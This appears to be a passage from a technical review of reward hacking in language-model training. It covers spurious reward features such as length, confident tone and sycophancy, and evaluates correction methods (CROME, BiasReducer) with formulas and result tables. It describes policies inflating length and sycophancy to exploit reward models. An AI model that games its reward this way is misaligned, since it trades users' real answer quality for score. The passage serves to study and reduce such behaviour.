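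The change in confidence in these equations also doesn't depend on how much the reward model values confidence, and the change in quality doesn't depend on the change in confidence. If $\rho_{LC}$ is negative and $\rho_{LQ}$ is positive, shortening the answers would raise confidence and lower quality as two separate side effects. A penalty that makes the weight on length negative would produce larger changes of the same kind. These changes match the direction of the GRPO results and don't require optimization pressure to move from length to confidence.

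Correcting the reward for one feature can make the policy shift further on the others if training stops at a fixed KL divergence instead of using a fixed β. Suppose the three features are independent and training can shift the policy's averages by a total distance d. With equal rewards on all three, each feature moves by $d/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58d. Without the reward for length, confidence and quality each move by $d/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71d. Confidence rises more because the same total distance is split between two features instead of three. But quality also rises more, whereas accuracy in the GRPO experiment fell.

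Lamparth and colleagues measured sycophancy in 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, probably because telling people they are wrong usually takes some explaining. A length penalty should therefore encourage siding with the user, yet the GRPO runs showed no significant change in sycophancy. The two results don't contradict each other, because they rely on different measures, but a correlation between two features doesn't guarantee that penalizing one will noticeably change the other.

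The GRPO result counts against the simplest causal account, in which length is the only spurious feature and contributes nothing to quality, because even a large penalty should then have left accuracy intact. The result is compatible with several spurious features, but also with a penalty that cut useful content. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could repeat the runs with a reward model whose scores do not change when hedging is edited in paired responses. If confidence still rose, shortening would be the likely cause.

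### Correcting many features together

If several spurious features share a common cause, correcting them together might work better. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to do this without listing the features. Their method, CROME, uses a language model to identify the qualities, such as accuracy or relevance, that make an answer to a given question good. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities at a time, and the reward model learns to rank the better version higher.

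The reward model also has to learn indifference to everything else. For this, the researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. A long answer and a short answer about paint are equally useless to someone asking about Roman emperors. If the reward model scores the long one higher, it is responding to something other than how well the question has been answered. For a score difference of Δ, the loss on a tie is

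$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right],$$

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

This avoids having to rewrite an answer's style without changing its content. However, a reward model could fit the tie labels by ignoring length only in off-topic answers, and still reward padding in relevant ones.

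With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares answers in pairs, CROME raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, reached 82.5%. CROME also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that should leave the ranking unchanged. Training without the tie pairs gave worse results, so learning what makes answers good was not enough on its own. But when the researchers used ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, CROME was less accurate than RRM on the hard chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

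Srivastava and colleagues also had CROME and the ordinary reward model each choose the best of 32 answers to each prompt. GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice in 45% of cases and the ordinary model's in 22%, and judged the rest ties. These results cover best-of-n sampling, not training against CROME.

*BiasReducer* tests both selection and training. It leaves most of the reward model alone and edits only w, the weights that turn the internal representation of an answer into a score. For each of seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, it finds the direction C in which the representation varies with that feature. It then reduces the weight along C:

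$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

The procedure uses the λ that changes scores the most while reducing accuracy on held-out preference data by at most 2 percentage points. One version applies a single edit, and the other combines up to four.

One of its benchmark tests consists of 1,000 pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and had at least as much formatting. Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 32.8% to 48.5% with one edit and 50.8% with several. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%, so this test can't detect overcorrection. The Chatbot Arena test of Kim and colleagues has the same weakness.

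The GRPO experiment is more informative. The researchers trained two policies for 80 rounds against RM-Mistral-7B, one with up to four edits and one without. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated answers to 100 new prompts, with instructions not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone.

| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
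| Original reward | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Edited reward | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Original reward | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Edited reward | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

These results are close to what the causal account predicts. The original reward made Qwen3-4B's answers 57 words longer with almost no gain in quality. The edited reward prevented most of that growth, and quality was slightly higher. Llama-3.2-3B's answers were shorter with the edited reward and about equally good. The differences in verbosity are larger than chance would usually produce with 100 prompts, but the difference in sycophancy for Qwen3-4B is only four answers.

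Selection gave similar results. When the reward model chose among 256 answers from Qwen3-4B, a single edit cut the share of needlessly verbose choices from 65% to 59%, and combining several edits also gave 59%. One edit may have been enough because it affected several features. The direction C includes whatever tends to accompany the target feature in natural answers. With a direction meant to represent the feature more narrowly, average gains on the three benchmarks fell from 6–16 percentage points to about half a point. This drop is consistent with related features having to be corrected together, but the narrower direction may have been a poor estimate.

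*BiasReducer* doesn't establish whether correcting one bias made another worse. Its tables cover only verbosity and sycophancy, which are both among the features it can edit, so they provide little evidence about untargeted ones. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged whether answers were more confident than their evidence allowed, but the tables omit those judgements, and the evaluation did not cover formatting. The quality rating took calibration into account, so a large rise in overconfidence would probably have lowered it. A rise of 4 percentage points, as in the GRPO runs with a length penalty, could easily have gone unnoticed.
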